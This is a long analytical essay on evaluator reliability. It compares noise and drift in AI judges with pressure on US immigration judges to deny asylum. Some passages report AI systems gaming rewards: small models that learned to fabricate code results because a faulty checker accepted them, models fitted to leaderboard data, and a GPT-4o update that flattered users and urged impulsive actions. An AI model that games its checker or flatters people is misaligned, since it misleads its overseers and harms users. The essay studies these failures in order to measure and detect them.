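Part of that luck lies in the judge's run and part in the choice of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these for the answers that models generate, and the same arithmetic works for a judge's verdicts. If each question's majority verdict appears in 86% of runs, variation between runs contributes 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.12 to the variance of 0.25 per question. The other 0.13 comes from the choice of questions. Unlimited reruns remove only the first part and leave a standard error of

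√(0.13 / 500) = 1.6 percentage points

Judging 1,000 questions once each would work just as well. Reruns are therefore most useful when new questions are expensive. Reruns can remove all the noise only if the developer cares about these 500 questions and no others, as with a driving test whose questions are public.

Yagubyan calculates that at a flip rate of 13.6%, a 100-question test judged once would contain 13.6 verdicts that differ from the judge's usual ones, and considers this enough to reverse the order of models up to ten points apart. But some of those flips favour one model and some the other, so the number of wins would typically stray from its average by only about three.

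The models' answers vary too, and rerunning the judge on the same answers does not reduce that variation. For a coding test of 164 questions, Wang calculates that two models' scores must differ by 11 points to rule out chance if the analysis ignores that both models answered the same questions. Pairing the answers by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. A developer who generates new answers for each run of the judge averages out the variation in both the answers and the judging.

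Adding questions does not correct a judge's bias toward one model. Suppose a judge favors long answers and so gives one of two equally good models an extra 3 points. With 500 questions, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and the lead would be too small to distinguish from chance. With 5,000, the standard error would be 0.7, and the developer would see a lead of more than four standard errors for a model that is no better. Leniency that affects both models equally does not create a false lead.

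Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found biases that do not cancel out. They used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers to multiple-choice questions against its own. The judge overestimated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underestimated models stronger than itself.

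### Training on verdicts

Let p be the share of raters who would prefer answer A if nobody made mistakes. If a fraction e of the labels are reversed at random, the share of labels in favour of A becomes

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

The errors shrink the lean towards A by a factor of (1 − 2e). Halving a lean quadruples the number of labels needed to detect it, so near-even preferences need about

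1 / (1 − 2e)²

times as many labels. That is 1.9 times at an error rate of 14%, 4 times at 25% and 25 times at 40%. The multiplier is larger for strong preferences, but those need few labels to begin with. An AI judge that departs from its usual verdict in 14% of runs adds the same noise to those verdicts as a 14% error rate.

If human raters' errors are random and independent, the multiplier is 1 / (2 × agreement − 1), where agreement is how often two raters agree. Agreement of 81% implies 1.6 times as many labels, 72% implies 2.3 times, and 63% implies 3.8 times.

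More formal work supports this scaling. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) derives a guarantee that requires the number of comparisons to grow at the same rate, apart from a logarithmic term. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise reversed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, but reward learning still followed the same trend as with clean labels, though less tightly. The reasoning in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) implies that an inattentive rater who registers only half of a small difference between two answers supplies about a quarter of the information.

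Developers also train models directly on the verdicts of an AI judge or an answer-checking program. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in such verdicts. These errors shrink the training signal to 1 minus the rate of wrong acceptances minus the rate of wrong rejections, which is again 1 − 2e if the two rates are equal. Some models tolerate a lot of random error. One improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, and to 76% with all rewards correct. But a Llama model's training collapsed at a 30% error rate, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

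Errors that a model can learn to cause are more dangerous than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a chosen word. Accuracy reached 86% with a correct checker but stalled at 64% when the word was "Certainly". When the word was "python", the model learned to write code with made-up results, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Training can collapse even if the checker makes very few such errors at the start, so its initial error rate is a poor predictor of the outcome.

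Gupta and Joshi report that the model did not learn to exploit the checker's mistake when the checker made it only half the time. A perfectly consistent mistake can therefore be worse for training than an erratic one.

### A single binding verdict

A decision to release a model may draw on thousands of graded answers, and random errors in those grades will mostly average out. But the final judgment of whether the model is safe enough is made only once. How reliable that judgment must be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

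Suppose that wrongly releasing an unsafe model would do 99 times as much harm as wrongly holding back a safe one. The developer should release a model only if the chance that it is unsafe is below 1%. Suppose also that 900 of every 1,000 candidate models are safe. An evaluator with a 5% error rate on both safe and unsafe models would clear 855 safe models and five unsafe ones, so about 0.6% of the cleared models would be unsafe, which is within the limit. At a 14% error rate, 1.8% of the cleared models would be unsafe, which is too many. The highest acceptable error rate is 8.3%, but it would fall to 1% if half of the candidates were unsafe.

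This also limits inconsistency, because an evaluator's error rate on yes-or-no questions with a right answer cannot be lower than its flip rate. A judge with a flip rate of 13.6% on such questions would fail the 8.3% requirement, and we could tell without knowing the right answers. Claude Opus 4.8's flip rate of 2.3% when checking coding agents' reports would not rule it out, but it could still fail by being consistently wrong.

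Close cases need many more repeated runs than clear ones to establish the judge's usual verdict. If that verdict appears in 86% of runs, the majority of three runs matches it 95% of the time. If it appears in 55%, the majority of 11 runs matches it only 63% of the time. Yagubyan suggests up to 50 runs for borderline release decisions. That would show which verdict the judge gives more often, but a case on which its verdicts split almost evenly is better treated as undecided.

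Medical examiners also make binding decisions from imperfect scores. *Conducting an objective structured clinical examination under COVID-restricted conditions* uses two measures for an exam taken by foreign-trained doctors. Decision consistency is the share of candidates who would get the same pass or fail result on an equivalent exam, and decision accuracy is the share whose result matches their true ability. Both should ideally be at least 0.80. At a consistency of 0.80, one candidate in five would get a different result on an equivalent exam, so evaluating a dangerous AI model would call for a stricter standard.

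### Shared mistakes

If a hundred human raters each wrongly reject 10% of good answers at random, an answer that one rater rejects will probably pass with the next. But a single AI judge that wrongly rejects 10% of good answers, and always gives the same answer the same verdict, will reject the same good answers every time.

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type, and much of the research on it concerns hiring. Creel and Hellman objected in 2022 that it can shut the same people out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves just as many people unemployed as a variety of algorithms would. They accept that varied algorithms would help more people if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, but they see no reason to expect extra jobs.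 Their reply is less convincing for asylum or AI evaluation, because neither has a fixed number of passes.

Varied judges also give those who should fail more chances to pass. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing each independent check. If its developer can try five times and needs only one pass, the model has a 41% chance of getting through. With one judge that always repeats its verdict, the chance stays at 10%. If the model must instead pass three checks in a row, its chance is 0.1% with independent judges but still 10% with the consistent judge.

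Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that sharing an algorithm can also leave firms worse off, even if the algorithm is slightly more accurate than each firm's own judgment. A second firm that judges independently may notice a good candidate whom the first overlooked, but a firm using the same ranking will not. In a later paper, Raghavan and Hedden describe the loss as modest and limited to particular conditions. In their simulations, a single algorithm that averaged many independent estimates produced the best results.

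AI judges do not supply many independent estimates. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families the same questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Their majority verdict was no better than the best single judge, apart from a negligible 0.2 points on one of the datasets.

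Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, about twice as many as panels of AI judges. This comparison favours people, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so any mistake that most of them shared counted as correct. The result for AI judges does not depend on that key, since they were worth 2.0 votes on another test with fixed right answers.

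Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the three wrong options. This agreement was higher among more accurate models. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) argues that such comparisons depend on what one assumes independent models would do, and on which models and questions one includes. For example, one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, so 33% is probably too low a baseline.

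Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank real CVs, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of that difference is justified, since any competent ranking puts unsuitable people near the bottom, but using different models clearly did not make the firms' decisions independent.

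AI judges can share mistakes and still disagree often. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), three strong models from different families compared the same pairs of health answers and all agreed on only 37.7% of them. Using stronger judges may not remove the shared mistakes. When *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used higher-tier language models, their median verdict repeated 82 of 83 confident errors by a specialised grading model. An AI judge that only matches the average consistency of human judges may therefore do more harm than they do, because its errors keep falling on the same answers or people.

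### Why consistency matters

Fischman gives two reasons, apart from accuracy, to value consistency in law. First, people can plan their lives around the law only if they can predict how courts will apply it, whichever judge they get. Justice Brandeis wrote in 1932 that it may be more important that a rule "be settled than that it be settled right". Second, it seems unjust for a defendant to serve longer than someone equally guilty because a different judge was assigned. Some scholars reply that the difference is only evidence that at least one of the sentences was wrong, not an injustice in itself.

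Predictability matters to AI developers too, since they need to know what standard their models will have to meet. Courts want people to adapt their behaviour to predictable rulings, but predictability has a drawback in training because the model also adapts to the evaluator's predictable mistakes.

Equal treatment matters less when an AI judge is scoring only a piece of text, because nobody is wronged if two equally good poems get different scores. Rival developers have a claim to the same release standard, and job applicants or benefit claimants have a stronger claim to equal treatment if an AI judge decides their cases. Using a single consistent judge only partly satisfies that claim. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that equally accurate models can make conflicting predictions about the same person. When they do, whoever chooses the model also decides that person's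 case, perhaps without knowing it.

For most AI grading, the main reason to want consistency is that inconsistency reveals error or wastes labels. How much of it matters, and what a developer should check, depends on the use:

| Use | Noise that matters | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models on the same questions | Occasion noise, which averages out, and pattern noise that favours one model, which does not. Level noise cancels if one judge grades every model. | A standard error that covers both reruns and the choice of questions, and a check for favouritism against trusted human verdicts |
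| Training on verdicts | Occasion noise, which increases the number of labels needed, and pattern noise that the model can exploit | Rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection, updated as the model changes, and a search for features that reliably earn undeserved rewards |
| A single binding verdict | Level, pattern and occasion noise | Error rates in both directions on similar cases with known answers, reruns on the case itself, and an estimate of what each mistake would cost |

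## How pressure changed decisions in immigration courts

An evaluator that is consistent enough this year may decide the same cases differently next year because its employer wants different results. Immigration judges face this pressure because they work for the Attorney General, who can hire and fire them, set their targets, and overrule their decisions.

### How an employer can influence judges

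Changing a court's judges is the simplest way to change its decisions. News From The States reports that the Justice Department has advertised for "deportation judges", and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports signing bonuses of 25% in some Democratic-led states.

Dismissing a judge also warns the others. Emmett Soper, a dismissed immigration judge from Virginia, told NOTUS that fear of losing the job was a "pretty effective technique" for getting more deportations. Soper added that the facts of many cases would support either a grant or a denial.

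A quota for completed cases favours whichever decision takes the least time. For example, if someone misses a hearing, the judge can order their removal without hearing the rest of the case. A limit on reversals gives judges a reason to decide as the Board of Immigration Appeals would, and the Board belongs to the same department as the judges. If the Board is strict, denying a claim is safer for the judge than granting it.

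The department can also make rules that bind every judge. In *An Empirical Study of Political Control over Immigration Adjudication*, Kim and Semet (2020) call rules and formal rulings direct political control, and threats to judges' jobs indirect control. A judge who denies a claim because a new rule requires it is doing the job properly, unlike one who denies it out of fear, but both denials lower the grant rate.

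### The quota of October 2018

The first Trump administration gave immigration judges a quota in October 2018. To earn a satisfactory rating, a judge had to complete 700 cases a year and have fewer than 15% of decisions sent back by higher courts, according to Blasingame, Boyd and colleagues in *Supplementary Materials for “How the Trump Administration’s Quota Policy Transformed Immigration Judging”*. Officials said they wanted to reduce the backlog. Critics expected the quota to produce more deportations, because a judge with a poor rating could be denied a promotion or lose the job.

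Blasingame and colleagues (2024) compared decisions made before and after the quota. They included only the 335 judges who heard cases in both the year before and the year after, so new appointments could not affect the result. They then matched each later decision with earlier ones by the same judge in the same city. The people in the matched cases also had the same nationality, detention status and use of English, and were alike in whether they had a lawyer and whether they had applied for asylum.

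| Outcome | Before | After | Raw rise | Rise in matched cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal ordered on the merits | 30.7% of cases | 38.8% of cases | 8.1 points | 2.2 points |
| Removal ordered in the person's absence | 13.4% of hearings | 18.3% of hearings | 4.9 points | About 1 point |

The raw rise on the merits is almost four times the matched estimate, partly because the cases changed. Asylum applicants, who were more likely than others to receive a removal order on the merits, rose from 34.8% to 42.0% of these cases. The raw figure also seems to leave out detained people, who made up almost half of the matched cases and on whom the quota had less effect.

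Removal orders on the merits rose most among Latino judges, by 10 points, but the data included few of them. They rose 3.6 points among Democratic judges, 3.7 among women and 4.1 among judges who had never worked for the immigration enforcement agencies, but did not change significantly among Republican judges. Democrats, women and judges without enforcement experience had previously ordered removal less often than their colleagues, so the quota made judges' decisions slightly more alike.

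Judges' fear for their jobs would produce this pattern, since those who were already strict had little reason to change. But a new legal rule could produce the same pattern if it barred a type of claim that only lenient judges used to grant.

The timing gives the quota explanation some support. Blasingame and colleagues repeated the analysis with false starting dates, and none produced a larger effect than the real one. However, they found a significant change only over longer periods, not between September and October 2018. They suggest that judges began adjusting early because the department had announced the quota in the spring. That is plausible, but a sudden change in October would have been stronger evidence.

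The estimates are probably less precise than they look, because the analysis treats different types of case before the same judge as independent. A judge who becomes stricter is likely to do so in many types of case. The study also reports that the quota led to nearly 7,000 extra removal orders on the merits in a year, but 2.2% of the 107,112 such cases in its data from after the quota began is only about 2,400. Cases the analysis left out, such as those of accompanying family members, may explain some of the difference.

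The Biden administration withdrew the quota in 2021.

### Weak evidence of control through appointments

Earlier research had found little sign that presidents controlled immigration judges by choosing them. Kim and Semet analysed more than 830,000 removal cases from 2001 to 2019. Trump's appointees ordered removal in 67% of their cases, compared with 53% for Obama's and 50% for George W. Bush's. But Kim and Semet found no statistically significant difference between the appointees of different presidents after controlling for more than a dozen characteristics of the cases, judges and courts.

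Appointments may still have made a difference. Trump's appointees decided only 23,026 of the cases. Under Trump, the estimated odds of a removal order were 41% lower with a Clinton appointee than with a Trump appointee, but the margin of error ran from 70% lower to 17% higher.

The sitting president was more clearly associated with decisions. Judges were 13% to 23% less likely to order removal under Obama than under Trump, depending on who had appointed them. Kim and Semet do not claim that the change of president caused this, because the government also changed whom it prosecuted. Obama prioritized people with criminal records, while Trump's priorities were much broader. That change alone should, if anything, have lowered the removal rate under Trump, since a criminal record usually makes it harder to stay, but other differences in the cases may have raised it.

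### Departures and denials in 2025 and 2026

In fiscal years 2025 and 2026, 279 immigration judges resigned or lost their jobs, according to TRAC, equal to 38% of the 735 judges in office at the end of fiscal year 2024. About 5% left each year under Biden. The government had dismissed more than 100 judges by the spring of 2026, while earlier administrations rarely dismissed more than a handful in a year. The Biden administration dismissed at least six of Trump's appointees.

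The government dismissed mainly lenient judges. A New York Times investigation, republished by the Miami Herald, compared judges' grant rates since Trump's return to office. Judges who were later dismissed had granted about 46% of claims, compared with 15% for those who kept their jobs and about 6% for newly appointed judges.

By June 2026, judges were denying 94% of asylum claims. Only 43% of the judges who decided claims in fiscal year 2026 were already serving before Trump returned to office.

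Many of the judges who stayed also became stricter. TRAC identified 130 who had decided asylum claims throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share of claims in 2026 than in 2021. The increase averaged 33 percentage points, with a median of 28. That average may cover all 130 judges or only those whose denial rates rose. If it covers only those whose rates rose, and the other judges' rates did not change, the average for all 130 was about 25 points.

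These 130 judges may not be typical of those in office in 2021. If the government tended to dismiss judges who kept granting asylum, judges who had become stricter would be overrepresented among those who remained.

### Why published grant rates differ

Published national grant rates for the same year can differ by more than a factor of two because they divide the same grants by different totals. EOIR's *Asylum Decisions* (2025) lists 26,545 grants and 82,263 denials in fiscal year 2025, so judges granted 24.4% of the claims they decided. Another 158,476 applications ended without a grant or denial, for example because the applicant withdrew or the court closed the case. Grants made up 9.9% of all these outcomes.

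*Asylum approvals plunge in Detroit as U.S. policy tightens* (Warren, 2026) gives a 2025 grant rate of 9.7%, probably calculated from the larger total. *FY2025 Immigration Court Data* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives 12%, but its percentages add up to 105%. Its 2025 figures for grants (12%) and administrative closures (8%) match the percentages calculated from EOIR's counts for the previous year, so someone may have copied those two numbers from the wrong year.

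The rates for more recent months are lower still. The New American's *Trump Admin Ends “Era of Amnesty” in Immigration Courts* reports 8.8% for the first half of fiscal year 2026. The Asylumist, an immigration lawyer's blog, gives 5.1% for March 2026.

| Period | Grant rate | Grants divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2024 (EOIR) | 45.7% | Grants and denials |
| Fiscal year 2025 (EOIR) | 24.4% | Grants and denials |
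| Fiscal year 2025 (EOIR) | 9.9% | All outcomes |
| October 2025 to March 2026 (The New American) | 8.8% | Grants and denials |
| March 2026 (The Asylumist) | 5.1% | Grants, denials and lesser forms of protection |
| June 2026 (TRAC) | 5.5% | Grants, denials and other relief |

The White House has cited an asylum grant rate of 7%. The Asylumist puts the rate for February 2026 at 4.9%, or 6.8% if lesser forms of protection are counted, so the White House may have included them.

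The trend also depends on which total grants are divided by. As a share of all outcomes, grants fell only from 12.0% to 9.9% between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. This hides most of the change in judges' decisions, because in 2024 more than half of applications ended without a ruling on asylum. As a share of decided claims, which is a better guide to how strict judges were, grants roughly halved. But that measure leaves out abandoned applications, which rose from 18,436 to 51,446, and some of those applicants may have given up because they expected to lose. If abandoned applications count as not granted, the rate also roughly halved, from 36% to 17%.

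### Other explanations for the fall

Grant rates were falling before Trump returned to office. TRAC reports that they dropped from over 50% earlier in Biden's term to 32% by its end, and it wrote in November 2025 that it saw no break in the trend when the administration changed. EOIR's counts show an earlier fall, from 48% in fiscal year 2015 to 26% in 2020. That decline also spanned two administrations, beginning under Obama and continuing under Trump. The rate was back to 48% by 2023.

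Whether the recent decline sped up under Trump depends on the measure. The grant rate fell by about 1.2 percentage points a month from August 2024 to January 2025, then by 1.8 points a month until August 2025 and 1.4 points a month until June 2026. But a rate close to zero has little room to fall, so proportional changes are more informative. In those terms, the decline accelerated from about 3% a month to 7% and then 12%. A decline that began under Biden may also have continued for different reasons under Trump.

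Changes in the law explain some of the denials. The Asylumist mainly blames two changes, both affecting people who arrived at the Mexican border. A rule the Biden administration introduced in 2023 barred most people who crossed without an appointment from getting asylum. The Trump administration then made agreements that let judges deny asylum and order people removed to a third country. The blog has no figures for how many denials resulted from each change. Grant rates for people who entered on visas would help estimate the changes' effect, because neither change applied to them. A federal court struck down the Biden rule in 2026, but the legal dispute continued.

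Cases may also have become weaker. The Asylumist says that many people whom the Biden administration let in at the border had very weak claims, which judges are now deciding. These extra claims could explain much of the fall in the grant rate, but they would not by themselves reduce the number of grants. Under Biden, judges decided roughly 6,500 asylum claims a month, and a grant rate of 38.2% implies about 2,500 grants. In June 2026 they decided about 14,000 claims and granted 771, or 5.5%. If they had still granted 2,500 and denied the rest, the grant rate would have been about 18%.

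The New York Times found that the decline remained after it adjusted for applicants' nationality, date of entry and detention, so a change in the mix of applicants is less likely to explain all of it. But applicants who match on these factors can have claims of different strength, and the adjustment cannot separate the effect of pressure on judges from that of new law that applies to everyone.

### The government's account and the lawsuits

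The White House's *Era of Amnesty Is Over* (2026) credits the fall in the grant rate to replacing "activist judges" with people committed to enforcing the law. The White House compares its 7% grant rate with the rate of over 50% earlier in Biden's term, although the rate had already fallen to 32% when Trump took office. EOIR (2026) says its staff have worked to restore "integrity, impartiality, and efficiency" and reports a record of nearly 974,000 completed cases in fiscal year 2026.

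The government and its critics therefore agree on one cause of the fall but disagree about which judges applied the law correctly, and grant rates cannot show which did.

The lawsuits concern whether the government may dismiss immigration judges at will. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, ruled in 2026 that the government may. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the board held that the Attorney General's constitutional power to dismiss the judges overrides the usual job protections. In June 2026 a federal appeals court agreed to a full hearing for two dismissed judges (Schumacher, 2026, *Federal Appeals Court Grants Full Hearing to Fired Immigration Judges*).

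The government dismissed Tania Nemer, an immigration judge in Cleveland, in February 2025. She had received the highest possible performance rating, according to Raw Story's *Trump's DOJ dealt a stinging blow as judge rejects 'sweeping' power claim* (2026). She says the government dismissed her because of her sex, national origin and run for local office on a ticket associated with the Democrats. On December 1, 2026, a federal court in Washington allowed her case to continue. It held that the president's constitutional powers do not permit dismissals that violate freedom of speech or the law against job discrimination (Naham, *Trump cannot simply fire 'all recently hired female immigration judges nationwide'*, 2026).

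The court has not yet decided why the government dismissed Nemer. Even if she wins, the ruling may not protect judges dismissed for granting too many claims, since such a dismissal is neither sex discrimination nor punishment for political activity. According to *Trump effectively ended asylum* (Romo, 2026), the Supreme Court will also consider whether some of the changes to asylum deny people due process.

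### Separating new judges from changed decisions

A court's grant rate can fall because stricter judges hear more of the claims or because individual judges grant fewer. Suppose that a court has two groups of judges:

| Judges | Share of claims before | Share of claims after | Grant rate before | Grant rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 25% | 50% | 30% |
| Strict | 50% | 75% | 20% | 10% |

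The court's overall grant rate falls from 35% to 15%. A quarter of the claims have moved from lenient judges to strict ones. At the old grant rates, which were 30 points apart, this move alone would lower the overall rate by 7.5 points. At the new rates, which are 20 points apart, it would lower it by 5 points. There is no reason to prefer either set of rates, so the usual solution is to take the average, 6.25 points. The other 13.75 points come from changes in the judges' own grant rates. In general,

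change in overall rate = Σ (change in share × average rate) + Σ (average share × change in rate)

where each sum runs over the groups of judges, and each average is the mean of the before and after figures. The first sum measures composition. The second measures changed behaviour, which includes anything that alters a judge's grant rate, such as fear, new law or weaker claims.

The published figures allow only a rough calculation for the immigration courts. The grant rate was 34.4% in fiscal year 2021, by EOIR's counts, and 8.8% in the first half of fiscal year 2026, a fall of about 26 points. The 130 judges who served throughout raised their denial rates by about 25 points on average, or 33 on the other reading of TRAC's figure. Judges who stayed therefore changed about as much as the courts as a whole, which suggests that most of the difference between the two periods came from judges changing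 how they decided cases.

Dismissals may still have played a large part. If judges deny more claims because they have seen colleagues lose their jobs, the calculation counts the extra denials as changed behaviour, even though dismissals caused them.

### More agreement without better decisions

In a large court with a grant rate of p, average disagreement can be at most about 2p(1 − p), so the maximum drops when judges deny almost every claim. If all the country's immigration judges had decided the same claims, this maximum would have fallen from 47% in August 2024, when the grant rate was 38.2%, to 10% in June 2026.

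Raw agreement can therefore rise even as judges become worse at recognising the same strong claims. Suppose two typical judges disagreed on 27% of claims at the earlier grant rate and on 8% at the later one. Their agreement would have risen from 73% to 92%, but kappa would have fallen from 0.43 to 0.23.

Greater agreement also does not show whether decisions have become more accurate. Suppose one judge grants 25% of claims, and another grants those plus a further 20% of all claims, so they disagree on 20%. Later, both grant only the same 5%, all from the claims they both granted before, and they no longer disagree. If the first judge's original 25% were the claims that deserved asylum, the average error rate has doubled from 10% to 20%. If only the final 5% deserved it, the average error rate has fallen from 30% to zero.

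## How AI evaluation drifts and how to detect it

If a model passes 80% of its safety tests in March and its successor passes 86% in June, the successor may be safer or the evaluation may have become easier. When an immigration court's grant rate changes, it is similarly unclear whether the claims or the judges' standards changed, because judges do not decide old claims again. A developer can check for drift by having an evaluator score old answers again and counting the verdicts that change.

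### New versions of the judge

Replacing an AI judge with a newer version can change its scores a great deal. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each. The twelve included five pairs of successive models:

| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
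| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 from one year to the next would have seen scores fall by 133 points even if its pupils wrote just as well. Sonnet 4.6 also agreed less with human scores than Sonnet 4.5 did.

Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points can correct a change in average leniency, but evaluators can also drift in other ways. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared successive versions of three open models on the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations, fairly evenly across weak and strong proposals. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment would make their scores match. Mistral Small 3.2 gave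 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and its lists of defects distinguished flawed proposals from sound ones, so someone who read only its comments would not have noticed the problem.

If an organisation had used these judges to select the best 30% of proposals, switching to the new version would have replaced 37% of the selection for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Rerunning the same version also changes the selection, but switching versions changed it by 12 percentage points more for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

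Newer judges aren't reliably more accurate either, as the near-chance scores of some leading models on TASTE also suggested. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found no significant gain in accuracy in nine comparisons between successive MiniMax models. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) used a fixed prompt to test how well successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama judged whether search results were relevant. The newer versions were not consistently better.

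### Edited instructions

Changing a few words in an AI evaluator's prompt can shift its scores more than replacing the model. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) told Gemini 3.1 Pro to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when undecided. Its average scores for summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.10 to 0.23, depending on which quality it was scoring. Replacing it with Gemini 3.5 Flash, without the stricter instructions, raised the averages by only 0.03 to 0.07.

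An edit to a rubric can also have too little effect. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criteria for judging 1,000 health conversations but kept the answers the same, so every verdict should have changed. Only 16.8% did with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check, but faulty criteria are unlikely to explain most of the failures. A developer who tightens a rubric therefore needs to check that the judge is applying the new wording.

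### Raters who revise their criteria

People may not know what they want from an AI system until they see its output. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners grade the output of a model that picked out names of people, companies and other entities in tweets. The practitioners needed criteria for grading but worked them out through the grading itself, which the researchers call criteria drift.

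Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided that it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. One of these two admitted to marking outputs as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades.

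Early and late grades in a batch may therefore follow different standards, and the later standard may well be better. The study shows that criteria drift happens but not how much it matters, because it did not count how many grades would have changed.

Later studies have measured changes in people's ratings, but much of that change may be occasion noise. In Zhang, Wang and Chen's *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The intraclass correlation between the two ratings was 0.59. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 1.01, so there may have been no shared drift. The weight they gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed about the same.

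Between the two rounds, the study tuned an AI system to the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas. The system's advantage disappeared after a correction for the change in ratings of the repeated idea. This is a good reason not to treat one round of ratings as permanent. However, the correction is uncertain by almost 0.6 points either way, so it could have hidden a small real improvement.

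In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people re-rated 71 of their conversations with AI models about two days later. Their trust in the answers fell, but the drop was barely significant (p = 0.045) and no other rating changed significantly, so it may be due to chance.

### Models that learn what the judge rewards

A model trained on a judge's verdicts can get better scores even though the judge has not changed. The judge would still give the old answers the same verdicts, so this isn't drift in the strict sense. But the judge may be less accurate on the new answers than on the old ones. In one case, small models learned to write code with made-up results because a faulty checker rewarded it.

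Training on data from a public ranking can have a similar effect. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, which uses similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They see this as evidence that companies can fit their models to the Arena instead of making them better in general. The rise alone doesn't prove that, because the model may have become better at answering such requests. They also estimate that access to the data was very unequal, with Google and OpenAI each receiving about a fifth and 83 open-weight models receiving 30% combined.

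Weaker pressure may do little harm. Zhang and Yang had proposals rewritten over six rounds with a judge's feedback and found no moderate or large gain specific to that judge. Training can involve many thousands of verdicts, which gives a model far more opportunity to learn a judge's weaknesses.

### Companies that choose their own tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. One of several changes was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

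OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it released the update because of the users' response. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

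OpenAI does not say that commercial pressure affected the decision, but its account shows that it gave more weight to evidence of what users liked, which also matters commercially, than to the judgment of its own testers. It has since committed to blocking launches over concerns like the testers', even when user tests look good.

A company can also improve its results by choosing which ones to publish. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test models privately and withdraw the scores, and that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, luck alone would put the best score about two standard errors above their true level. Meta's variants presumably differed in quality, so part of the best one's lead would have been real.

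Some of the study's researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same ranking. They disclose this and say they began investigating after the Arena seemed to show one of their models to users less often than its rivals. They recommend publishing every score and limiting each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. Selective publication can distort the ranking without any voter changing a verdict, so checking the voters for drift would not reveal it.

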